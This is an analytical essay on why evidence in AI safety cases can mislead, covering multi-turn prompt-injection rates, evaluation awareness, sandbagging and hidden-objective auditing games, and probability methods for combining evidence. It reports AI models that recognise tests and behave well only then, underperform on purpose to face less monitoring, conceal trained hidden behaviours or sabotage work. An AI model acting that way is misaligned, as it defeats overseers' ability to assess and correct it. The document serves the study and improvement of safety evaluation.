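Most safety tests of language models grade the reply to a single message. Anthropic criticised this practice in a paper of 13 November 2026, which Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal that the user is planning a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

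When a scam unfolds over a conversation, each trial should be a whole conversation. A developer with 30,000 clean replies to single messages can put an upper limit on the failure rate per opening message, but not on the rate per conversation, which is what matters to potential victims.

Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks over a conversation on 15 models from five companies. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% of the time over a conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.1% to 73.3%. Part of the increase comes from the attacker having more tries. The conversations averaged about five prompts, and five separate tries at 2.7% each would succeed at least once about 13% of the time.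 If Cisco's rate counts whole conversations, extra tries explain only about half of the 24.7% for GPT-5.4.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) kept the harmful goal and the set-up the same, and measured the model's safety separately from the pressure the attacker applied. Safety declined as the conversations grew longer, and the results suggested that more dangerous or more effective prompts were not the cause.

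A developer can't correct for this by multiplying its single-message results by a standard factor. Three Amazon models in Cisco's study resisted attacks better in conversations than on single messages. For one of them, Nova Micro, 64.9% of the single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 30.9% of the longer ones.

A test can also be unrealistic in what it counts as success. A model that refuses every message about suicide would score perfectly on a test of refusals but give no help to someone in danger. Anthropic wrote that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Longer tests reveal other failures. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a study in which models became more likely to acknowledge a risk of suicide after the user had mentioned it several times.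 Even so, 14% of their responses encouraged the user to keep talking to the model.

Capability tests have a similar problem, because real users can try again and choose the best result. Google DeepMind originally gave its model one attempt at each task in a test of AI research skills and reported a score of about 0.15. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. A claim that the model lacked these skills, if based on the first score, would have poorly reflected how people use the model.

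### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

A developer can adjust the zero-failure rule for evaluation awareness. If a model recognises a fraction r of its tests, chosen at random, and always behaves well in those, only the remaining tests can reveal a failure, so the upper bound becomes 3/(n × (1 − r)). With r at 20.6%, the bound for the invoice agent would rise only from 1.5% to 1.9%. If the agent recognised 95% of its tests, the bound would be about 30%. If it recognised all of them, the 200 clean trials would put no limit on its rate of misconduct at work.

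In practice, nobody knows r. Researchers can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. Recognition is also unlikely to be random. A scenario with an obvious temptation may look more artificial than a routine invoice, and the model would then recognise exactly the tests that the safety case depends on.

According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers it possible that the company's models recognise tests more consistently and understand their monitoring better than researchers believe. Anthropic also warns that a model might deliberately do badly on a capability test to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring.

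METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised the same problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how well it could detect misconduct. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misconduct that the assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment had missed other misconduct too. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

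Some researchers are more pessimistic. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Dan Selsam as writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are hard to extend beyond the test setting, but he sees fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they aren't doing it for some long-term goal. These views are compatible, because a model that cheats clumsily in tests is evidently not hiding everything, but a more capable one might.

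Developers can make their tests harder to recognise. Anthropic has studied a measure called the "realism win rate", which captures how easily transcripts of an automated audit can be told apart from real use, and has tried giving the auditor resources from real deployments. For the invoice agent, the company could build its tests from last month's e-mails. A good realism score would be backing evidence for the purpose test, but the company would have to measure realism again for each new model, since a more capable model may detect clues that the previous one did not.

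### Evidence about an earlier system

An AI product can differ from its tested version even when its name stays the same. In Cisco's study, switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that the researchers had seen no public benchmark or model card showing such a difference. A safety case for the model with reasoning on would badly mislead customers who left it off.

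New models also arrive faster than evidence about them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for misconduct. When OpenAI published its findings on 27 August, it had already launched GPT-5.

A slow experiment suffers more from this than a quick test, and the best example is a biology trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether language models give beginners "uplift", meaning added ability to do something dangerous. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block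 dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

To complete the core of the work, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models managed it (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

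The numbers behind this null result are too small for a developer to cite it as evidence that language models don't help beginners make viruses. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting beginners' chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

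Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, so it would have missed one about 64% of the time. If the models had made no difference, the trial would have produced a null result about 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the null result is therefore 95 divided by 64, or roughly 1.5 in favor of no effect. A reviewer who began undecided between "no effect" and "doubled odds" should now put about 60% on no effect. If the alternative is a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, she should put about 78% on no effect.

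Other results of the trial point weakly towards some uplift:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. They also succeeded about six days sooner.
- At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models got that far.
- When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that models multiply success at a "typical" task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

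Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after low completion rates weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than an analysis they had committed to in advance. It is still evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, for these models and users. The trial also shows why a high score on written biology questions is poor evidence of practical danger. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

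The participants used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4 series, and got access to GPT-5 only in August. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because later models may make fewer errors and people may learn to use them better. A developer that cites the trial to support a model released in 2026 has to explain why that model would help a beginner no more than the older ones did. It would need new capability tests to do that, and the old trial would then add little.

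### Failures that nobody noticed

An operating record contains only the failures that someone noticed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. In July Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models that dated back to April. If either company had written a safety case in early June from its list of known incidents, the list would have made its record look better than it was. The latest months of any operating record are the least complete, so a reviewer should ask how long it took to discover earlier incidents before counting recent months as clean.

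A developer can adjust the zero-failure rule for missed failures in the same way as for recognised tests. If the developer notices a fraction d of failures, the upper bound becomes 3/(n × d). If a monitor catches only half the failures, the bound doubles, so the developer needs twice as many clean trials to support the same claim.

Even with a complete transcript, graders can miss failures or disagree about what counts as one, so the number of failures a test finds depends partly on who grades it. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations* describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models. They agreed poorly, because some put safety first while others gave more weight to keeping the patient engaged or to the patient's culture.

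Developers increasingly use language models as graders because they can read far more transcripts than people can. Anthropic warned in its November paper that these graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models made by the same company. A grader might, for instance, pass a dangerous reply because it opens with a warning. Kumari also reports on a benchmark that Anthropic introduced in August to measure how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging research is harder than spotting a leaked price, but a developer still has to show that its grader is good enough at detecting the failures its claim covers.

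### Measuring detection with planted faults

A developer can estimate a detection rate by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find. In the invoice example, a colleague planted breaches in the logs. If the reviewers found eight out of ten, the company could estimate their detection rate at 80%, which would raise the upper bound on the agent's breaches from 1.5% to about 1.9%. Even if they found all ten, they might still miss some breaches. Reviewers who miss 26% of breaches would find all ten about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the reviewers might be missing up to about a quarter.

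Planting a fault in a model is harder than planting one in a log. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to do it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a known fault, and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to find it. Four research teams searched for a hidden objective this way, according to the technology news site Techzine.

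Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, however well they do. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains why auditing games are hard to repeat. A team that has learnt the answer can't play the same game again, and there are too few expert auditors to keep forming new teams. Auditors also differ in skill. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to carry out the audits, since a fresh copy of an agent remembers nothing of earlier games. According to Techzine, these agents exposed up to 42% of the hidden behaviours in certain cases, and had most trouble with complex behaviours and those that appeared only in a particular context.

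In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the game on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right, and repeated it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

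With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. But another tool, which altered the target's internal computations to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

The rates behind these averages varied widely between faults. In ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a hidden behaviour to do with animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The rates also depended on how the models had been trained. When models had learnt their behaviour from documents that described it, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of audits with the best tool. That tool helped much less when models had learnt from example conversations, and most of the improvement disappeared if those models had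 also received the stronger training against confessing. A developer's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kind of fault and how it was planted.

These rates also show how little a clean audit can prove. If an audit found 58% of faulty models and never accused a sound one, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.42, or about 2.4, and would raise a 50% probability that the model is sound to about 70%. With a detection rate of 35.5%, the probability would rise to only 61%. Real audits probably do worse, because the investigator in AuditBench knew that every model had a hidden behavior, while a real auditor has to decide whether there is one.

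In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) put auditors in that more difficult position. One team trained some models to underperform on capability tests and gave harmless ones odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors misjudged most of the models, missing one that was underperforming and raising false alarms about harmless ones. When they were later allowed to train the models, training on a single correct answer restored the underperforming models' full performance. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had too few models to estimate detection rates.

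In a blind test of its own procedures, Anthropic ran a lighter version of its pre-deployment audit on two normal models and three that it had trained to sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data. It had not trained these three to hide what they did. If an audit catches models like these, it has passed a basic check, but the developer still doesn't know how often it would catch a model that conceals its sabotage.

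The same uncertainty affects every planted fault, since a fault that arises by accident in training may be easier or harder to find than a planted one. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A real model that plans its deception might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, or might adapt to resist the auditors' methods. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by planting several kinds of fault, including some designed by people trying to defeat the audit. When a reviewer can't tell which kind a real fault would most resemble, she should use the lowest measured detection rate.

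## Why many pieces of evidence may add up to little

A developer that can't make any single test conclusive may offer several. Ten fairly good results can together be strong evidence, with each pass removing some of the doubt the others left, but only if the tests would mislead for separate reasons. If one flaw could produce every pass, the tenth result adds almost nothing, even if the testers worked as hard on it as on the first.

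### One weakness behind several tests

In a hypothetical example, a model takes three safety tests. Safe models always pass, but each test also passes 20% of unsafe models, so a single pass has a likelihood ratio of 5. The tests are independent if an unsafe model that passes one is no more likely than other unsafe models to pass the next. In that case, an unsafe model has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, chance of passing all three. Three passes then have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.008, or 125, which raises a 50% probability that the model is safe to 99.2%.

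A shared weakness is one flaw that would make several pieces of evidence misleading at the same time. In this example it could be evaluation awareness. Suppose that 10% of unsafe models recognise all three tests and behave well until the tests end. Each test still passes 20% of unsafe models overall, so the other 90% must pass it at a lower rate, x:

0.1 + 0.9x = 0.2

This makes x one ninth, or about 11%. If nothing else connects the tests, the share of unsafe models that pass all three is:

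0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

The likelihood ratio of three passes is now about 10 instead of 125. A reviewer who began at even odds and assumed the passes were independent would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 0.8%, when it is about 9%.

| Tests passed | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with the shared weakness | Probability of safety with the shared weakness, from 50% |
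|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 90.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 9.9 | 90.8% |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | just under 10 | 90.9% |

More tests with the same weakness can't raise the ratio above 10, because a tenth of unsafe models will pass them all. In general, if a fraction w of unsafe systems can exploit the weakness, the ratio can't exceed 1/w. But a fourth test without the weakness, if it also passed 20% of unsafe models, independently of the first three, would multiply the ratio by 5, to about 49, and raise the probability that the model is safe to 98%.

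The weakness may also lie in how people built or graded the tests. If the company forgot to forbid the invoice agent from promising suppliers early payment, no test based on its written instructions would count such a promise as a breach. Each test passes 20% of unsafe models with or without the shared weakness, so the separate pass rates don't reveal it, and a reviewer has to ask what the tests have in common.

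### Arguments with two legs

Engineers have long tried to protect safety cases against this problem by supporting the same claim with two separate arguments, called legs. For the protection software at Sizewell B, one leg was about the quality of the development process and the other was a direct evaluation of the finished software. A British defence standard suggested combining a logical proof with statistical testing. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) pointed out that nobody had a formal theory of how much a second leg adds, and offered the beginnings of one.

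In their model, each leg combines evidence with assumptions to support a claim at some level of confidence, meaning the probability that the claim is true. One leg might claim that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, because it has handled 4,603 test demands without a failure. That record gives 99% confidence if the test demands represent real ones and are independent of each other. An engineer who isn't sure of these assumptions should have less confidence. If she cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, her doubt is at most:

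**a(1 − p) + p**

An assessor's doubt depends on *a*, the doubt that the evidence leaves when its assumptions hold, and *p*, the probability that they don't. If both are 1%, her total doubt is almost 2%, about twice what she would infer from the test alone. She can reduce *a* by running more tests, but her total doubt can't fall below *p*.

A second leg with different assumptions can take it lower. Suppose the two legs are equally strong, and let *r* be the probability that the assumptions of both are false. If two sound legs are cautiously given no more weight than one, the doubt is at most a(1 − r) + r. Bloomfield and Littlewood set *a* and *p* at 10%, so either leg alone gives 81% confidence. The benefit of the second leg then depends entirely on *r*:

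- If the assumptions always fail together, *r* is 10% and confidence stays at 81%.
- If *r* is 5%, confidence rises to 85.5%.
- If *r* is 1%, as it would be for independent assumptions, confidence rises to 89.1%.

Confidence can't pass 90% here because the calculation treats two sound legs cautiously. If we instead assume that two sound legs settle the matter, independent legs would give 97.2% confidence, but Bloomfield and Littlewood suspect that this is unrealistically optimistic.

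Legs of different kinds can add more confidence. A proof that software meets its formal specification leaves no doubt about the software, provided that the specification captures what the engineers need. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. Adding the 81% testing leg raises this to 98.1% if the two legs' sets of assumptions are independent. If there is a 5% chance that both sets are false, confidence is 94.5%, so the remaining doubt almost triples, from 1.9% to 5.5%.

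Bloomfield and Littlewood consider independence unlikely. Engineers who discover that their tests didn't resemble real use have reason to wonder whether they misunderstood other things too, such as the requirements behind the specification. Similarly, an AI developer that misjudges how customers will use its model may write unrealistic tests and also give its monitor the wrong list of things to watch for.

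### When good news lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied the combination of testing and proof more closely. They used a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that shows how a change in one belief should affect the others. The expert in their model is unsure whether the specification is correct and whether the test oracle, the standard for judging each test result, is correct. She can't observe either.

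Their model rests on several assumptions:

- A wrong specification makes a high failure rate more likely.
- A system always passes verification against a wrong specification.
- A wrong oracle never reports a failure.
- The test inputs perfectly represent real use.

They chose the second and third to be deliberately pessimistic, and described the last as unrealistic.

In one example, successful verification alone leaves a 12% probability that the system fails on at least 1 in 1,000 demands. A run of 4,602 tests without a failure, on its own, leaves the same probability. Together they reduce it to 4.5%, which is a large improvement, but multiplying the two probabilities would have given 1.4%.

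The example is also favourable, because it uses a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, when the chance would be 17.5% if their errors were independent. At 17.5%, the same formula gives a doubt of about 7%, and at 25% it gives about 9%. How much the same two successes are worth therefore depends heavily on whether their hidden assumptions tend to fail together.

A good result can even lower confidence. In another example, an expert is 99.6% confident in the claim before testing. The system then handles 17,921 test demands without a failure, and her confidence falls to 67%. She had expected a failure rate of about 4 in 10,000, which is within the claimed limit but should have produced about seven failures. So she suspects that the oracle can't detect failures, and her estimate of the probability that it is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. She also believes that a wrong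 oracle often goes with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification with a worse system, so she becomes less confident in the system too.

The effect can also appear when someone adds a second leg:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None yet | 80.0% |
| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The tests and the verification each raise confidence on their own, but adding the verification to the tests increases the doubt almost ninetyfold. The expert had given a system with a correct specification only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so verification against a correct specification would almost always have found a fault. Because verification against a wrong specification always succeeds, the success raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%.

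Littlewood and Wright caution that real experts might never hold such beliefs, for example near-certainty that the specification is correct. They also made pessimistic assumptions, which partly account for the reversals. The examples prove that such a reversal can happen, but they can't show how often it does.

A reviewer can use the idea without the full model. If similar agents had given in to 2% of temptations, she would expect about four breaches in the invoice agent's 200 tempting cases. An agent with that rate would have only about a 2% chance of a clean record. The invoice agent's record may be clean because it is better than the others, or because the people reading its logs are missing breaches. Before accepting the result, she could plant breaches in the logs and see whether the readers catch them.

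### Claims that need every sub-claim

Several tests of one claim can make a developer overconfident. A different mistake is to be as confident in a claim as in each of its sub-claims when the claim is true only if all of them are. If ten sub-claims are independent and each has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

It can be as low as 50%. Each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being false, and if no two are ever false together, these chances add up to 50%. At the other extreme, all ten sub-claims might be false in exactly the same circumstances, and the probability that all are true would then be 95%. The Fréchet bounds express these limits for any number of sub-claims. If n sub-claims have confidences c₁ to cₙ, then:

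**max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ probability that all are true ≤ the smallest c**

The probability that at least one sub-claim is true is at least the highest confidence in any single sub-claim, and at most the sum of the confidences or 100%, whichever is smaller.

The lower bound for "all are true" is useful because it holds however the sub-claims depend on each other. To guarantee 95% confidence in a claim that needs ten equally uncertain sub-claims, a developer must have 99.5% confidence in each. A common cause of failure makes several tests of one claim less valuable, but it makes a claim with many necessary parts more likely to be true, because the failures coincide instead of adding up.

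Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidences or adding the doubts at every step of a safety case. Both calculations give very low confidence for a large case and take little account of how its argument works. Their 2025 paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, replaced them with a method that starts from the reason for having several sub-claims. Assurance 2.0, their approach to writing and checking safety cases, requires reviewers to deal with defeaters (possible objections to the argument) and confirm that the argument is logically sound before they calculate anything.

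The assessor starts with the evidence and works upwards. She estimates the probability that each basic claim is true given its evidence, then combines the sub-claims at each step using the rule that fits how they are related. If a step depends on conditions stated in a side-claim, she also multiplies the result by her confidence in that side-claim. The paper applies the rules to three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

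| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All needed, each building on the one before | Multiply conditional confidences of 90%, 89% and 95% | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the possible circumstances | Take the average | 85% |
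| Each supports the whole claim, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

A reviewer learns very little from a safety case that reports only the three confidence levels. The justified confidence in the main claim could be anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on an argument that the developer may not have written down.

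In one of the paper's examples, taken from a study of AI safety cases by Barrett and colleagues, the main claim is that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer must detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more day. The estimated confidences in these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them is correct and gives about 22%. Adding the doubts instead gives 115%, which makes the lower bound on confidence zero.

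Averaging the confidence in sub-claims is right when exactly one of several circumstances will apply, such as when an invoice comes from one of three countries, but wrong when the top claim fails if any sub-claim fails. For example, the invoice agent stays within its scope only if the access and purpose sub-claims are both true. With 95% confidence in each, the safe figure for the top claim is 90%, not the average of 95%.

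The side-claim rule can be too pessimistic. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated code analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this by 90% confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent, and get just under 90%, which is less than testing gave alone. But even if the two methods overlapped completely, the testing would still support 95%. If the only doubt is about independence, a fairer figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

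### The dispute over numerical confidence

Some safety engineers think no such calculation deserves much trust. In a 2016 NASA report, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods. When they slightly changed the examples that each method's inventors had published, they got implausible results. They also worried that numbers give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby recount three of their objections and reply to each.

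First, an average can hide one very weak sub-claim. If 19 sub-claims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, the average is still 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers using their method would reject the weak sub-claim when they checked the logic, before calculating an average. This deals with a sub-claim at 5%, but someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough to accept a sub-claim. If reviewers accepted one at 70% instead, the average would be almost 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the two older calculations as a supplementary warning, since both react sharply to one weak sub-claim.

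Graydon and Holloway also showed that a developer can change the result by dividing its argument differently. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would support less confidence than the whole. A better answer, also found in their method, is to weight each sub-claim by its share of the risk. The ten new sub-claims then split the original's weight, and the result stays at 72.5%.

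The third objection concerns a method in which confidence that a hazard list was complete hardly affected confidence in the system's safety. Lowering the first from 85% to 0.01% lowered the second only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply succeeds here. They treat completeness as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it, so 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5% confidence in safety, and 0.01% gives almost none.

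These replies leave open where the numbers come from. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon surveyed five ways of expressing confidence and found none ideal for every purpose. The proposals that used Bayesian networks relied largely on expert judgement for their probabilities. He also describes a trial in which twelve experts estimated how likely a specimen system was to fail. Three doubters gave very high failure rates, and the others' average estimates appeared to span two or three orders of magnitude. When experts differ by a factor of 100 or more, the result can depend more on which experts are chosen than on the formula used.

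One alternative is to count the doubts, or "defeaters", that the developer has dealt with, for instance "3 of 4 defeaters eliminated". Graydon notes that this count, known as a Baconian probability, can be high even when the claim is probably false, because nobody may have thought of the most important defeater.

Estimates of likelihood expressed in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. They acknowledge that numbers contributed to the Challenger disaster, because managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals. They argue that assessors can use numbers to compare arguments and see which estimates matter most, but should not accept a system because its total is high.

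Such a calculation can show a reviewer that a very small claimed risk is not credible. If an argument is correct with probability P, then:

**overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)**

Suppose a developer argues that its model meets the limit proposed by Buhl and colleagues, a 1 in 10 million chance of a catastrophe per year. A reviewer is 99% confident in the argument and thinks the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 100 times the limit. Even with 99.99% confidence, the risk would be twice the limit. The reviewer doesn't need exact figures to see that nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

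### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting means treating two descriptions of the same evidence as separate support. A developer might describe one successful test in a technical report, summarise it in a system card and use it to get a certificate. Suppose the test has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and a reviewer starts at even odds that the system is safe. If she counts the three documents as independent passes, she will put the probability that it is safe at 99% instead of the 83% that one test supports.

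Two reports may overlap only in part. Suppose two reports on the invoice agent each cover 150 tempting cases without a breach, and 100 of these cases appear in both. Together they cover 200 different cases, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. Adding the two totals would count 300 cases and give a bound of 1%, which is too low.

Backing evidence is easy to count twice. Suppose a record shows that the engineers tested the right version. A reviewer who gives the test result its full weight because of that record, and then treats the record as further evidence of safety, has counted it twice. The same problem arises with the opinion of an expert who has already read the test report. She may add knowledge of her own, but the part of her opinion that comes from the report is already in the case.

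Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and colleagues proposed a way of organising a safety case that makes it easier to avoid counting the same evidence twice. As Graydon describes it, the developer keeps a confidence argument alongside the safety argument. The confidence argument records possible weaknesses in the evidence and reasoning, how thoroughly the developer looked for them, and why any that remain are acceptable. A record of the tested version would go there, so a reviewer could see that it supports the test and is not a second finding about the agent.

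A reviewer can also ask which other items she would have to discard if a particular test turned out to be invalid. If these include the summary, the certificate and the expert's opinion, she should give them and the test together only the weight of the test. If an auditor had repeated the test on new cases, the new results would keep some value of their own.

### What makes evidence diverse

Evidence is diverse to the extent that it would take a different mistake to make each piece misleading. A developer can vary the team, the method, the data or the assumptions, and each change protects against different mistakes. The table gives examples for the claim that the invoice agent doesn't misuse its permitted tools.

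| What differs | Example | Weakness it can remove | Weakness that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | A second group reads the same logs without seeing the first group's verdicts. | One reader's oversights | The agent recognised the simulated invoices. |
| Method | Researchers examine the model's internals for signs that it treats tests differently from real work. | Reliance on behaviour that the agent may fake | The researchers' method misses some kinds of deception. |
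| Data | Engineers build new cases from last month's real e-mails. | Gaps in the original cases | The readers overlook the same kind of breach. |
| Assumptions | Software blocks any e-mail that contains another supplier's prices. | Reliance on the agent's good behaviour | The software fails to recognise some prices. |

Changing only the team is the weakest of these if everyone works from the same material. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that in some two-legged arguments, two groups of analysts work from identical evidence without communicating. This can catch a mistake in reasoning, but if the evidence is misleading, both groups may reach the same wrong conclusion. Automated graders can create a similar problem. Two copies of one language model barely count as separate teams, and graders from different companies may still overlook the same things if they follow the same instructions.

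Even a large and competitive community can share a mistake. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists overestimated the accuracy of their results, although many groups had checked one another's work.

A second leg helps more if the developer chooses it to avoid a known weakness of the first. A reactor's protection system may monitor temperature on one channel and pressure on another, but its designers need to know which faults each measurement would reveal. In an AI safety case, the developer could start from the defeaters of its main test. If the most serious one is that the model may recognise the test, another hundred scenarios from the same simulator will help little. A limit on the model's permissions would help much more, because it holds whether or not the model recognises the test. Bloomfield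 and Littlewood expect this choice to have a drawback, since a leg that avoids the first leg's assumptions has less to build on and may need more evidence.

The developer should also test whether its evidence is as diverse as it looks. It could run a set of deliberately unsafe models through all its tests and count how many pass every one. With 56 such models, the number Sheshadri and colleagues trained for AuditBench, and the three tests from the invented example, none or one would pass all three if the tests were independent, compared with five or six if they had the shared weakness. The set would have to include models that can recognise tests, because otherwise the count could not reveal that weakness.

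## What an audit, certificate or rating establishes

An outside auditor can add some diversity to the evidence in a safety case, since she works for a different organisation and may use different methods from the developer. But people use the word "audited" for very different examinations, some of which involve no contact with the AI system. A reviewer has to find out what the auditor examined before deciding how much weight to give the result.

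### Four meanings of "audited"

Suppose the company in the invoice example buys its agent from a developer that advertises the product as "independently audited". The phrase could describe any of these situations:

| What happened | What a good result implies about the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| An outsider tested the agent. | The tested version behaved well in those tests. |
| An outsider verified the developer's claims. | What the developer said about the agent is accurate, as far as the auditor checked. |
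| An assessor certified that the developer's management process meets a standard. | The developer has a procedure for managing AI risks, which it may or may not have applied well to this agent. |
| Experts graded the developer's practices. | The agent comes from a company whose general practices the experts rated highly. |

Testing an agent gives direct evidence about it. Verifying a developer's claims usually gives backing evidence, and its value depends on what the developer chose to claim. If the developer claims only that it tests every agent before release, an auditor can truthfully confirm this even if the agent failed its test.

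A certificate for the management process is indirect assurance. The best-known standard for such certificates is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires measures including a policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews, but sets no limit on how often a system may fail.

Good management may still make safe products more likely. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment that covers both the process and its outcomes, because neither alone gives a complete picture of a system's quality. They assume, as most researchers do, that the process shapes how the system behaves. They don't claim to have shown this, which would take long studies across several fields.

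Company ratings are less specific to any one system. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers. In July 2025 they graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, but no company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. A reviewer can use the index to see where a developer's policies are weak, but not to tell a safe model from an unsafe one by the same company, because the index grades the company as a whole.

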